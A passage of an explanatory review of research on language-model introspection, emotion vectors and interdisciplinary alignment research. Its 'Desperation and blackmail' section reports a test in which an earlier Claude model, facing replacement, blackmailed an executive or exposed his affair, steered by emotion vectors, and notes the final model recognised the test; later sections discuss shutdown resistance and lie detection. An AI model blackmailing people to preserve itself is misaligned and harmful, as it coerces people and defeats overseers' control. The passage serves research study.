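| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The detection rates leave out incoherent answers, which were common when the injection was strong.

When the models guessed wrong, they tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things, above all apples. If they had some access to the content of an injection, their wrong guesses should have been close to the right answer, such as "butter" for "bread". When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in a middle or late layer. Right guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. For injections in one layer, they came after about 43 words, compared with 12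 for wrong guesses.

They conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Continued steering then makes the right word more likely to come up. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which a person may notice a real disturbance and then invent an explanation for it. Lindsey had made part of the same argument, writing that the interesting question was how the model detects an injection at all. If Claude works like Qwen, naming the right concept adds little evidence for introspection.

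Some of Qwen's detections are also doubtful. In many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to say that a different model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one layer and strength where this happened much less, Qwen still said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the detection rate in the same conditions, so a general tendency to accept strange claims could explain a good share of the detections, but not all of them. Lindsey's unrelated questions might not have revealed this tendency, because Qwen also rarely said yes to plain questions that lacked the story about injected thoughts.

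In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, report that detection of injections relies on feed-forward blocks that respond to many different directions, so a single direction that happens to favor "yes" cannot explain it. Removing the directions involved in refusing requests improved detection by about 50%, so models may register more injections than they report.

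### Neurofeedback

An injected vector puts a model in a state it would never encounter in normal use. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), Li Ji-An and four colleagues, all from neuroscience or psychology departments, studied states that a model produces by itself. They adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which a computer converts a person's brain activity into a score and displays it while the person tries to change it. For example, a person looking at pictures of spiders tries to lower a fear score by whatever mental strategy works.

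Ji-An and colleagues scored a model's activations along a chosen direction as it processed sentences about moral and immoral behavior. Suppose a layer has two units and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A sentence about helping a neighbor produces the activations (3, 1), so its score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A sentence about robbing the neighbor produces (−1, −2) and scores −2.2. The first sentence gets the label 1 and the second gets 0. After seeing up to a few hundred labeled sentences, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence or shift its own activations toward a given label.

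The models learned to do both to some extent. They did best with a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and less well with directions that had no obvious meaning, especially those that accounted for little of the variation in the activations. Control was much weaker when the researchers supplied the sentence than when the model could write its own. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and control only a small part of their activity, which they called a "metacognitive space".

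But anyone who reads the sentences about the neighbor can guess that 1 means good and 0 means bad. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, argue that a model could succeed in the same way, by continuing a pattern in the text without any special access to its activations. They removed the examples and had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, with a score after each turn. They told the models to maximize the score but did not explain it.

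In one condition, the score was higher when a probe read the activations as more positive in tone. Another condition reversed the scoring, so a reading that scored 70 in the first would score 30 in the second. A model that controls its activations should move them in opposite directions in the two conditions. On one of the main tests, the activations drifted toward the positive in both conditions, and also when the scores were random. Across four models and three sets of sentences, Aoki and colleagues found only small and inconsistent signs of control.

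A month later, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, ran a larger version with ten models and 42 ways of calculating the score. With a fixed sentence, seven models showed no control. The other three could move the score in the requested direction, but their scores when asked to raise it and when asked to lower it differed by at most about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Models that wrote their own sentences could change their scores by up to 24 points, but the scores could change just as much when other models wrote the sentences for them. Most of the apparent control in this kind of experiment can therefore come from word choice.

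These experiments are more consistent with models monitoring their internal states than with models controlling them. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) combines neurofeedback with injection, changing the model's internal state while the text stays the same. The model's report about its state also changed, so the model could not have relied on the text alone. However, the injection may have changed how the model interpreted the text, which could have changed the report without any self-monitoring.

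### Judgments about grammar

Linguists depend on introspection more than most scientists do. To find out whether a sentence is grammatical, they usually ask speakers of the language whether it sounds right. A researcher can ask a model the same question, but can also read the probabilities the model assigns to sentences. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in 2023, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, that researchers should not treat the two methods as interchangeable.

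Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether a model's judgments reflect its own probabilities better than they reflect another model's. This is a test of privileged access, which means knowing one's own states in a way that outsiders cannot. A model can describe itself accurately without such access. Aoki and colleagues describe a model that could report its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. But its reports followed the style of what it had just written, so it reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting was. A second model that read the same text could guess the temperature just as well.

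The linguists tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights. For each minimal pair, they calculated how much more probability a model assigned to one sentence than to the other, then asked it in several ways which sentence was better or whether each was acceptable. They compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with the probabilities from every other model, including models that differed from it only in their random starting weights.

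The near-twins matter because similar models tend to agree. Suppose a model's answers have a correlation of 0.20 with its own probabilities, 0.19 with those of a near-twin, and 0.12 with those of an unrelated model. Similarity could then explain most of the gap between 0.20 and 0.12, which would otherwise look like self-knowledge. In 2025 Felix Binder and colleagues reported that models trained to predict their own behavior predicted it better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues suggest that similarity might explain this too.

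In their own study, they found no advantage for a model's own probabilities beyond what similarity would predict. They got the same result when they asked models to choose the more likely next word, even in nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where there was no right answer to make the models agree.

Comparing a model with its near-twins would miss some kinds of self-knowledge. If two models assign almost the same probabilities, a model that reports its own perfectly will also seem to report its twin's. The low correlations are more informative, since the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25 in the grammar test. But the researchers asked which sentence was better English, not which one the model found more probable, and a model might treat these as different questions. The word-prediction test is less open to this objection.

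Newer work by the linguist Pasternak (2026), *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, supports treating judgments and probabilities as separate kinds of evidence. He tested whether models understand stress, which he marked with capitals. If the question is "Who did Phil give a book to?", then "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. All 17 models did better than chance when he compared probabilities. Small models did worse when he asked them to choose, but several larger ones did much better. His explanation is that models rarely write words in capitals for emphasis, which makes the probabilities less reliable but doesn't prevent a capable model from understanding the capitals when it reads them. He compares probabilities to producing language and judgments to understanding it, and people can also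 be better at one than the other.

### How both results can be right

Mahowald is an author of both the study that found no introspection about grammar and the one that replicated Lindsey's experiment. The results are compatible because the two studies test different things. A model might detect a large disturbance to its activations but be unable to report the probability it assigns to a sentence.

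The two studies also used different standards. Lindsey tested whether a model's report depends on a state he had injected, by comparing trials with and without the injection. Song and colleagues tested whether a model's reports fit that model better than they fit a similar one. A model that can detect only unusual states could pass the first test and fail the second, because Song's grammar experiment never put it in such a state. The two groups also tested different models, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. Together, the studies suggest that some models have a narrow ability to notice internal disturbances, but they offer little reason to trust a model's explanation of how it reached an answer.

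### Emotion vectors

A chatbot may say that it is glad to help or sorry about a mistake. Such statements are weak evidence of emotion, so Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), with Lindsey as senior researcher, looked for emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They chose 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate", and for each one had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed directions that varied a lot in emotionally neutral text, because these were unrelated to emotion.

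The resulting vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol for pain and asked for help getting more. Only the dose varied between versions of the message. The "terrified" vector was much more active in later layers at 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous dose, than at 1,000.

Psychologists often describe emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are. Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the vectors and found much the same arrangement. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated with pleasantness at 0.81, and the second with intensity at 0.66. The researchers were not surprised, since the emotion words alone might produce a similar pattern. The result is a useful check on the vectors but gives little evidence of whether the model has anything like emotions.

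These vectors also affected the model's choices. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, and gave each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings, and those that activated "hostile" had low ones. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity chosen half the time against an equal rival would be chosen about 77% of the time after the "blissful" increase and about 15% after the "hostile" decrease.

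### Desperation and blackmail

The researchers also used a test in which Claude plays an AI assistant at a company. The assistant learns from emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They had to use an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognized the test so often that it never attempted blackmail. In one form of the scenario, the earlier version blackmailed the executive 22% of the time.

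Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail substantially more common, and subtracting it made blackmail less common. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect. When the researchers subtracted a lot of the "calm" vector, the model often told the whole company about the affair instead of attempting blackmail.

As with any steering experiment, this shows that the vectors can change the behavior, but not that they normally cause it. Sofroniew and colleagues also have some evidence that they do. They wrote six versions of the scenario and ran each 50 times without steering. The "desperate" vector was generally more active in the versions that led to more blackmail, even before the model began its reply. But six versions are very few, and a more threatening message might increase both the vector's activity and the blackmail without one causing the other. Better evidence is that blackmail fell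 when they subtracted the vector, which suggests that the activity already present was contributing.

*How Emotions Affect LLMs*, an article from Luo Lab, a Stanford neurobiology group, concludes from this work that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" can be useful for language models. It calls it debatable whether a model's emotional computations can teach us about those in biological brains.

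### Representing, acting on and feeling an emotion

A model can represent an emotion that nobody in the conversation has. In the Tylenol example, the user is cheerful, but the "terrified" vector is active because the situation is dangerous. Claude also used similar vectors for the emotions of users, the assistant and characters in stories. A model needs such representations to predict what a desperate character will do, much as a novelist needs them to write about one.

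A state that acts like an emotion also changes what the model itself does. The blackmail and preference experiments are evidence of such states, which Sofroniew and colleagues call "functional emotions". One difference from human moods is that the vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the current passage, rather than how a particular character feels throughout a conversation. The researchers trained a probe to find a lasting emotional state. It did well on dialogues like those in its training data, but on ordinary documents the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion. A model could still retrieve information about an earlier emotion through its attention heads when needed.

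Sofroniew and colleagues stress that neither finding shows that Claude feels anything. One could build a program that becomes more reckless when a variable called "desperation" rises, and few people would conclude that the program suffers. The introspection research is relevant to consciousness under some theories. Under the "higher-order thought" theory, a state is conscious if the system has a suitable thought about that state, so a model that registers its own states might have conscious ones. Lederman and Mahowald mention this theory but take no position on whether the ability they found is of the right kind.

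Asking the model doesn't help much either. Nobody has established what a model's answers measure when researchers give it a personality questionnaire, and a clinician's interview would have the same problem. Lindsey told Scientific American that when a model describes its conscious experience, "more likely than not, it's making stuff up". Qwen's reports of having hands suggest that this can happen easily.

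## Whether wider participation changes the questions alignment research asks

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems reliably do what people want. Psychologists doubted people's accounts of their own minds decades before anyone tested a language model's accounts of its own workings, and researchers trained in neuroscience, linguistics and philosophy ran several of the main tests. Cases like this suggest that outsiders change what alignment researchers study. That involves three separate claims: that outsiders bring methods, that they raise new questions, and that their questions change what AI companies do.

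The claim about methods is the easiest to check. Anyone can trace lesions to neurology and minimal pairs to linguistics, then check whether they revealed something that engineers' methods had missed. Showing that outsiders raised a new question requires evidence that they asked it before AI researchers did, and that AI researchers were not about to ask it. Showing that a question changed what a company did requires a specific decision, such as a new test or policy, and some reason to think the company would otherwise have decided differently. Timing alone is not enough, since a lawsuit or bad publicity may have prompted the same decision.

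### Two groups study the same models

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts the history of two groups that studied the inside of language models in parallel for several years. The older group came from natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, where many linguists also work. Its members were analyzing recurrent networks by 2016, the year of Linzen's first agreement study. They held their first workshop, BlackBoxNLP, in 2018, and by 2020 the field's main conference had a track for their work.

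The newer group began by studying vision networks. In 2020 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explaining such a network through its weights, to distinguish this from the usual approach at the time of highlighting the pixels that most affected a network's answer. In 2021 researchers who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic turned to language models. The people who joined this effort often came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether. Many of them believed that AI might threaten human survival and that understanding models could reduce the danger.

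Until the middle of 2023, the safety-driven group mostly shared its findings on blogs, forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the wider alignment community opposed publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many language researchers therefore didn't know how much work the group was doing, and the newcomers often repeated what language researchers had already done. For example, in a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading member of the newer group, credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although two other teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Language researchers had found by 2019 that some probes seemed to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones, a lesson the dead-salmon paper repeated in 2025. They had also been working on sparse representations since at least 2018, five years before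 *Towards Monosemanticity*.

Some of the newer group's work was original. Its account of induction heads explained how pairs of attention heads work together, whereas earlier studies had described individual heads. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the group with making interpretability popular. Both come from the older community and list their own papers among the precedents, so they have some interest in who gets the credit, though the publication dates are easy to check.

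The newcomers therefore brought fewer new methods than they thought, but they did have a different purpose. Language researchers had mostly wanted to know what a network had learned about language, while the newcomers wanted to know whether looking inside a model could help prevent a catastrophe. This is some evidence that new people can bring new questions, although these newcomers shared a worry about AI rather than training in another science.

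### A call for social scientists

Geoffrey Irving, a machine learning researcher, and Amanda Askell, who had a doctorate in philosophy, explicitly asked for outsiders while both were at OpenAI. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) starts from a common plan for alignment, which is to ask people many questions about what they want and train a system on the answers. The plan depends on good answers, but people have biases, lack specialized knowledge and can think through only so much, and different ways of asking a question can bring out different mistakes.

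Irving and Askell's main example is debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Suppose someone asks where to go on vacation. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first says the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person could not have thought of this alone but can judge the exchange. They hoped the best strategy in such a game would be to give true and useful answers.

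That hope depends on the judge. Debate will lead to better conclusions if judges correct their biases once someone points them out. But if they enjoy having a bias confirmed, they will reward the system that confirms it, and training will produce systems that are good at doing so. Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps when the judge's ability is above some threshold and does harm when it is below. Finding that threshold is a problem for psychology. Language models in 2019 could not argue well enough for a realistic test, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people as the debaters, which would require careful experimental design but no knowledge of machine learning. They also announced on OpenAI's website that the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists.

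In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University later ran a similar experiment, in which people judged answers to questions about stories they had not read. The judges were right 84% of the time when two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers, and 74% of the time when a single reader argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The senior researcher, Samuel Bowman, has a doctorate in linguistics. Askell, a philosopher, moved to Anthropic, where she has worked on the character and values that the company trains into Claude.

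The broader change that the title called for has been slower. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes research with human participants as still rare in AI safety and ethics. People do help train and test models, but usually by supplying ratings or trying to provoke bad behavior, and researchers seldom study the people themselves.

### Measuring the distance between fields

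Several groups have tried to measure how far apart the relevant fields are. Most compare AI safety, which includes alignment and preventing catastrophes, with AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as discrimination and draws more on the social sciences.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified the 4,564 authors with at least two papers by the keywords in their work, then linked co-authors. In the resulting network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. If the purely safety and purely ethics authors had found their co-authors at random, about half of the collaborations among them would have stayed within one field.

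The gap is real, but two other figures in the study make it look less dramatic. First, 51% of these authors had used terms from both lists and counted as mixed, so many people are in the middle. Second, the fields depend on a few well-connected people for contact, but most of that dependence has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics. The top 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of fragile contact. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%.

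Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers say instead of who wrote them. They had a language model score about 3,500 papers on how much each engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own. It classified 95.4% as disengaged and only 59 papers as attempts to bridge the two. Some of this disengagement is to be expected, since a paper on a narrow technical problem has little reason to discuss the other field. They also found that the fields share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They warn that when fields work separately, one may rediscover the other's ideas without citing them, as Saphra and Wiegreffe describe in interpretability.

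Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers about studies with human participants and interviewed 17 of them. Researchers of every kind valued such studies more than their own practice reflected. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did and saw less advantage in human studies over methods such as automated tests. But they still seem to favor studying people when a problem is urgent. For a serious harm that is already happening, the survey's statistical model implies that technical researchers rated human methods 0.42 points more useful than other methods, while sociotechnical researchers, who study AI in its social setting, rated them 0.74 points more useful. For a distant and less serious harm, it implies that technical researchers rated human methods 0.29 points less useful than other methods and sociotechnical researchers rated them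 0.03 points more useful.

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, where people are probably more open to other disciplines than usual. They also acknowledge that those who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in human research. The survey may therefore understate resistance elsewhere.

None of these studies measures interpretability separately, and none shows that more contact between fields would change the questions researchers ask. Two fields may share few authors because their questions already differ. Establishing causation would require following similar research groups over time to see whether those that brought in domain scientists changed their questions more than those that did not.

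Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about their own influence on AI. *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, October 2026) presents a citation analysis by Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra, which found a growing but narrow connection between the fields. AI mostly supplies neuroscience with tools, and much of what it borrows in return is classical concepts. Duarte considers today's resemblance between AI and the brain mostly conceptual. One commentary among the responses on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page argues that citations may underestimate neuroscience's influence, because people take ideas with them when they change fields. Researchers like Lindsey, for example, may use a habit of thought from neuroscience without citing anyone for it.

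The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), published a day after Duarte's essay, is an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, with an appointment at Stanford. It presents neuroscience and AI as having grown apart since their shared beginnings. Its forecast is that AI will help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience may still have something to teach AI in the long term. If that is right, neuroscientists who want to influence alignment soon may contribute more through their experience of studying complicated systems than through new facts about the brain.

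### Can self-reports be trusted?

In 2022 a team at Anthropic led by Saurav Kadavath tested whether language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Psychologists clearly asked this question about people first, but it is less clear that AI researchers needed them to ask it about models. The practical motive is obvious, since a model that can predict when it is likely to be wrong can warn its user.

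Outsiders made the question of whether models can introspect more precise. A model can predict its own mistakes without introspecting, because anyone can guess that an obscure question will be harder than a common one. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether models have privileged access to information about themselves, while Lederman and Mahowald distinguished noticing a disturbance from identifying it. These distinctions changed what counts as evidence. Their effect on company decisions is harder to show, although Anthropic itself ran the original injection experiments.

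### How people come to rely on machines too much

Over-reliance has the clearest origin outside AI. In the 1990s, psychologists who studied pilots and other operators found that people often accept an automated system's output even when their instruments contradict it. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described such over-reliance in 1997 as a form of automation misuse.

AI researchers later encountered the problem in their own work on explanations. Bo and colleagues recount how the field of explainable AI built methods on the assumption that people make better decisions when they can see a system's reasons. Experiments then found that explanations can make people rely on a system too much and decide worse. Suppose that a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right:

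| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Person's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |
| With explanations | 78 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 80 |

Explanations make people trust the program more often, whether it is right or wrong, and people who see them do no better than the program alone. Nobody could discover this by studying the program. Interpretability could have the same effect if a convincing account of a model's internal computations led people to trust answers they should have checked.

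OpenAI has also taken up this question. In October 2025 it said that it would add emotional reliance on its chatbot to the standard safety tests for new models, and that it had consulted more than 170 mental-health experts. By then researchers had run large experiments on emotional reliance, some with OpenAI's participation. But the company was also facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide and heavy press coverage. The experts probably influenced what the tests measure, but it is much less certain that OpenAI would have introduced the tests without public pressure.

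### The dispute over model welfare

Philosophers asked about the moral status of machines long before language models existed. Hilary Putnam discussed civil rights for robots in 1964. In 2024 a group that included the philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and David Chalmers argued that AI companies should take the possible welfare of their systems seriously. Another member, Kyle Fish, had by then joined Anthropic to work on the subject. In August 2025 the company let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly out of concern for the models.

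Of the three questions, this one offers the best case that outsiders changed what a company does, because it is difficult to see how ordinary engineering would have led to such a feature. But influence ran in both directions. Anthropic has said that it supported an early project on which the 2024 report was based, so the company was already interested enough to pay for outside work.

Anthropic went further in October 2026 by forbidding users to subject its models to "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior". The rule took effect on November 12 and covers only extreme cases, according to *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (Business Standard, October 2026). Users may still lose their temper, write disturbing fiction or do research. Anthropic does not claim that Claude can suffer and says it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral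 status.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, rejects this approach. He argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He also objects on safety grounds, because he thinks models will become very hard to control if they are taught in training that their welfare matters (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, December 2026).

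Nobody has a test that could settle whether a model suffers, and Suleyman's confidence seems greater than the evidence allows. His prediction about control does not depend on the answer, since a model could act to protect its interests without feeling anything. Researchers could test that prediction by training two copies of a model on the same text, adding statements that its welfare matters to one copy's training data, and comparing how readily each accepts being shut down or retrained. Suleyman's view implies that the copy trained on the added statements would resist more, but it might resist less if it learned to expect fair treatment. A rule for users doesn't require telling a model anything, although published rules may well end up in the training text of later models.

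Whichever side is right, the dispute has turned a philosophical question into a question about what makes a model accept correction, which alignment researchers would recognize as part of their field.

### What philosophers offer interpretability

Philosophers have also argued that they can help with the technical research. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) take three open problems in interpretability and look for the philosophical question behind each.

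One problem is how to divide a network into parts. Researchers often talk as if there were a single correct division. Williams and colleagues compare this with biology, where a scientist may study an ecosystem, an organ or a molecule, and no level is the true one. On this view, researchers should judge a division by whether it helps them explain, predict or control the model. It would then matter less that sparse autoencoders with different random starts produce partly different lists of features, as long as each list is useful.

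Another problem is the word "feature", which researchers use both for something in the model and for what that thing represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. In the invented network that chose between "are" and "is", unit 1 is a vehicle and "plural subject" is its content. This distinction separates the question of what a model represents from the question of whether it uses single units or directions across many units to represent it.

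The third problem, detecting deception, bears most directly on alignment. A probe might distinguish true statements from false ones, but a false statement can be an honest mistake. Lying seems to require at least something like a belief that the statement is false and an intention to mislead. Researchers who want to build a lie detector therefore have to decide what would count as a belief or an intention inside a model, and whether current models have either.

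These clarifications are good, but so far they are only an argument for what philosophy could do. An experiment that came out differently because a philosopher helped design it would make a stronger case. Lederman and Mahowald's study of injected concepts comes close, since its main result depends on a distinction that the original experiment drew less sharply.

### Reasons for skepticism

Insiders might have asked the same questions a little later anyway. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) draws a lesson for AI safety from how a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. Hunger, for example, can direct everything an animal knows toward finding food. An alignment researcher might ask how a few goals could keep the same kind of control over an AI system as it becomes more capable. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, had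 already written at length in 2022 about how simple drives might steer a more powerful learning system in the brain. Outsiders and insiders can arrive at the same question independently, though Byrnes is hard to place in either group.

Borrowed terms such as "introspection", "emotion" and "aphasia" can also mislead by suggesting that a model has what a person has, before anyone has shown it. Biologists have objected to borrowed terms too. One essay on The Transmitter's site argues that calling artificial neural networks "model organisms" could distort funding priorities and ignores the explanatory value of the evolutionary history that living things share. However, the disciplines these terms come from have often helped correct such mistakes, as they did for personality questionnaires and introspection.

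The most practical obstacle is access to the models. Lederman and Mahowald could not repeat the injection experiments on Claude, so if Claude works differently from Qwen, only Anthropic can find out. One policy manager told Bo and colleagues that much of the evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in making their models look robust. Outsiders can still raise questions, but each company decides whether anyone will answer them for its best models.

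### Fellowships, workshops and grants

Saphra and Wiegreffe say MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, has been a key way into interpretability since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have also granted millions of dollars for interpretability research.

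A small grant can produce useful work. On the funding site Manifund, Zhonghao He asked for $600 a week for four to eight weeks to survey what neuroscience could offer interpretability. Nanda supported the request in Manifund's *Surveying neuroscience for tools to analyze and understand neural networks*, writing that he had no background in neuroscience and expected some of its techniques to be useful for his work. A commenter worried that the task was too hard for someone with little experience in either field. Zhonghao He had named the same risk in his application, and his solution was to recruit experts from both fields. The result was *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, the 2024 guide to neuroscience methods by He, Achterberg and colleagues.

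Workshops let people exchange questions without changing jobs. At the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 meeting, Leshinskaya and Webb's workshop, *Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks*, brought together psychologists and computer scientists who study the inside of models. One speaker, the computer scientist Jiahai Feng, had taken up the binding problem from psychology by investigating how a model that reads "Laura is a physicist. Greg is a nurse." keeps track of who has which job. He reported that sufficiently large models in two families mark each person and the matching job with a shared internal label.

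Studies with human participants are harder to enter this way because they cost more. In Bo's survey, researchers ranked lack of time as the greatest barrier, followed by lack of funding and difficulty finding participants. One interviewee lost a grant and could not run a planned neuroscience study of people working with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Reputation was also a barrier for a woman in a theoretical research group, who said she avoided human studies because colleagues would see them as "woman" research and take her less seriously.

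People who enter alignment research may still have to work on someone else's questions. Fellowships tend to attract and select applicants who already share the program's concerns, and supervisors strongly influence what junior researchers study. One doctoral student told Bo and colleagues about an advisor who mainly wanted better benchmark scores. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while still making the work look like a doctorate in AI.
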